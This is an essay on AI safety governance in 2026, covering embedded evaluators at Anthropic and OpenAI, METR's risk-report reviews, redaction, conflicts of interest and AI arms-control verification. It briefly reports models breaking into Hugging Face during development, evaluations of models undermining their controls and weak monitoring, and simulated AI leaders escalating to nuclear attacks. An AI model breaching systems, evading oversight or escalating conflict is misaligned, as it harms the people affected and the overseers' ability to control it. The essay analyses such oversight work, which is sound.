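The AI safety community has become much better organised since 2019. It has institutes, fellowships, regular meetings with Chinese scientists and former members in government. But most of its gains concern the testing of commercial models. The main agreement on military AI is the 2024 promise by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Neither government gave up much to make it, and they would probably have made it without the experts.

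This is consistent with Maas, who claimed only that experts can advance arms control. American arms controllers were already well organised around 1960, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came in 1972. Still, the years since 2019 suggest that better organisation is not enough. When the Pentagon wanted Claude for all lawful uses, the outcome depended on who controlled the model and what a court would allow.

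### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside experts usually need a company's permission to study its unreleased AI models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

One argument for such access is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models broke into the Hugging Face platform during development, long before any final test could have caught the problem. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

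Outsiders could learn a good deal without working inside a company. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of the model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

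The next review, published on 20 October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report and did not have employee-like access. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

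*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up the veto in the arrangement it announced on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, although *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

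In November, METR used high access for the first time to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company had reported publicly that the increase was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in the private version of that report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known how close to two the company's estimate was.

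METR also reported on whether this speed was dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, but outsiders can't check its reasoning. In 1959, by contrast, Soviet scientists could challenge the American interpretation of new seismic data in detail, including which stations to count.

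OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that it has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

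Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Transluce accepted an even more important restriction. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses, though they will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one of these. If Apollo is right that the worst risks may arise before release, the public will not see Transluce's findings on the models that matter most. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

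This is less new than it may seem. Cold War governments also chose who could see the evidence and what those people could publish. In the 1980s the head of the Livermore laboratory blocked a correction of Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser. METR, by contrast, could at least publish its disagreement under Anthropic's October terms.

The bigger change is who receives the secret findings. Hans Bethe's 1958 study of a test ban went to the officials who had to advise Eisenhower. The full Transluce report will go to OpenAI's own overseers, and the published terms do not mention any government. Officials could require such reports by law, or CAISI could do similar work if it had the funding. Until then, an evaluator may be unable to share findings that a government needs.

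### Disagreement over Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Three years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had signed the center's statement on extinction risk. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

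The signers and Anthropic agree that self-improving AI could be very dangerous, but disagree about whether a company that believes this should build it. Anthropic's supporters can argue that a leading company can raise standards for the others. The evaluators give them some evidence, since Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's. The signers can reply that OpenAI then offered something much weaker, while Anthropic's research was getting faster.

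This kind of split makes it easier for officials to do what they already wanted. They can cite Anthropic's warnings to support regulation or its decision to keep building to oppose it. The signers do not share a programme either. They range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who generally want AI to develop faster, so they fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community poorly.

Nuclear experts were also divided, over the hydrogen bomb and then over the test ban, yet the arms controllers still got treaties. But Bethe and Teller argued partly about things that could be measured, and better instruments eventually settled much of that part of their dispute. AI researchers have less to measure, and their measurements are rough. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI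 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

The AI field in 2026 resembles seismology in 1959, when experts had very little data. Better data might narrow the disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but it would not settle whether Anthropic should race to lead the field, just as seismology could not settle how much risk of Soviet cheating was acceptable.

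### Who pays the experts

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it. Anthropic can also withdraw any power METR has over it, whereas the government supervisors who work inside banks, whom Amodei chose as a comparison, have legal authority.

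Some other evaluators have closer business ties. The consulting firm Accenture, which helps organisations adopt AI, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, 40 times CAISI's budget. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

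Evaluators can limit their financial ties to the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and the use of OpenAI's equipment and offices. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but admits that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Rules for evaluators also do not cover the many company employees who advise governments or sign public appeals.

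Like AI researchers, nuclear experts depended on the institutions they judged. Most of Bethe's 1958 group worked for the government or its weapons programmes, but the group still found that a monitored test ban could be safe. A Livermore physicist might get a bigger laboratory if the government approved a new weapon. But nuclear experts did not hold shares, whereas an AI researcher with stock can become rich if a model succeeds.

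How much an expert's financial ties matter depends on what the expert is saying. When 1,300 developers and company leaders ask for the means to slow down, their financial interest mostly makes the warning more believable, though some of them may gain from making their products sound powerful. When an evaluator with ties to a company says that its models are safe, those ties are a reason for doubt. METR's reviews have been critical enough to show that it is not simply repeating Anthropic's views. But METR's independence matters most when it concludes that the risk is low, because that conclusion is the most useful to Anthropic.

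### Twelve years for a treaty

About twelve years passed between the first serious American-Soviet discussions of arms control around 1960 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Puerto Rico conference on AI safety took place less than twelve years before December 2026. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace stays the same, the next twelve years would bring as much progress as 24 years at the earlier rate.

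Advice can go out of date before officials use it. METR published its review of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. A treaty would face a much longer delay. Toby Ord, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, cites the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project to argue that developers cannot safely leave safety research until just before they build very powerful AI. Their secrets would leak, he argues, and rivals would be close behind.

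However, experts do not always need a decade. The partial test ban took about three weeks once Khrushchev was willing, because a draft was ready, and the US requirement to report large AI models took about six months. Rapid AI progress can also create chances to change policy, as Mythos did in 2026. Rapid progress is therefore a bigger problem for experts who need years to develop an idea than for those who already have a workable text.

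The measures that governments adopted quickly were also easy to abandon. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, whereas the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. To survive a change of president, a rule usually has to be in a law or a treaty, and AI has not made those any faster to negotiate.

### Verification and the example of seismology

Governments may need experts most to work out how to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement on AI. Eisenhower's officials could not have worked out on their own which secret nuclear tests a monitoring network would detect. Physicists gave them an answer, which let them consider a test ban without having to trust Moscow.

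In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers should do similar work. They work at an American national laboratory and presented the paper at a leading machine learning conference. They complain that AI researchers often focus on superintelligence while armed forces are already adopting AI. Diplomatic conditions are also poor, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

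Verification succeeded under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Soviet and American experts could check such a measurement against an agreed standard. No comparable test can show that an AI model will behave safely. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to convince all the experts, let alone a rival government.

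AI also creates a problem that the test ban did not have, because governments ordered nuclear tests but may not intend everything an AI model does. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which researchers told five language models to act as national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A government that relied on such a model could sign an agreement in good faith and then break it without meaning to. Simulations are weak evidence of what armed forces would let a model do, but inspectors would still have to check for behaviour that the model's owners had not predicted.

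The paper therefore proposes that countries define the capabilities they want to ban and agree on which code, training data and records inspectors may see. It also suggests monitoring the computing power used for military AI, if research confirms that more computing power makes such systems more dangerous. Limiting the monitoring to military AI would spare ordinary businesses, but a government could train a military model in a civilian data centre, so inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart. The paper gives a similar difficulty in biology as one reason the Biological Weapons Convention never got a formal verification system.

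Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, is more hopeful. He thinks verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if experts focus on chips and start preparing early. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it.

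If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a country could split a run of twice that size between two data centres so that neither exceeded the limit. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they had been computing, and the limit would have to fall as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

Seismologists could detect a nuclear test from abroad because the explosion sent waves across borders. A data centre's electricity use can show that it is busy, but not whether it is training a weapon or a chatbot. Checking an AI agreement would probably require access to the site, so the closer precedent is the American seismic stations that the Soviet Union allowed near its test site in 1986.

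Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to those stations. Amodei called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage Gyges quotes. They could make it harder for companies to argue that outside inspection is impossible, much as the stations weakened the claim that Moscow would never accept monitoring. But the stations let Americans observe a rival country, while METR is an American organisation inside an American company. Beijing would have little reason to rely on its word, especially with most of the best evidence redacted. A study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz also discusses, found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and great trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. AI verification will probably face the same problem.

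Verification research can also give opponents of an agreement new arguments, as it did for Teller. Opponents of an AI treaty will probably use such research the same way, and a method that detects most violations may not satisfy a senator who wants all of them detected.

That is a reason to start the research before negotiations begin. Seismologists solved most of their problem only about ten years after Kennedy and Khrushchev stopped arguing over inspections.
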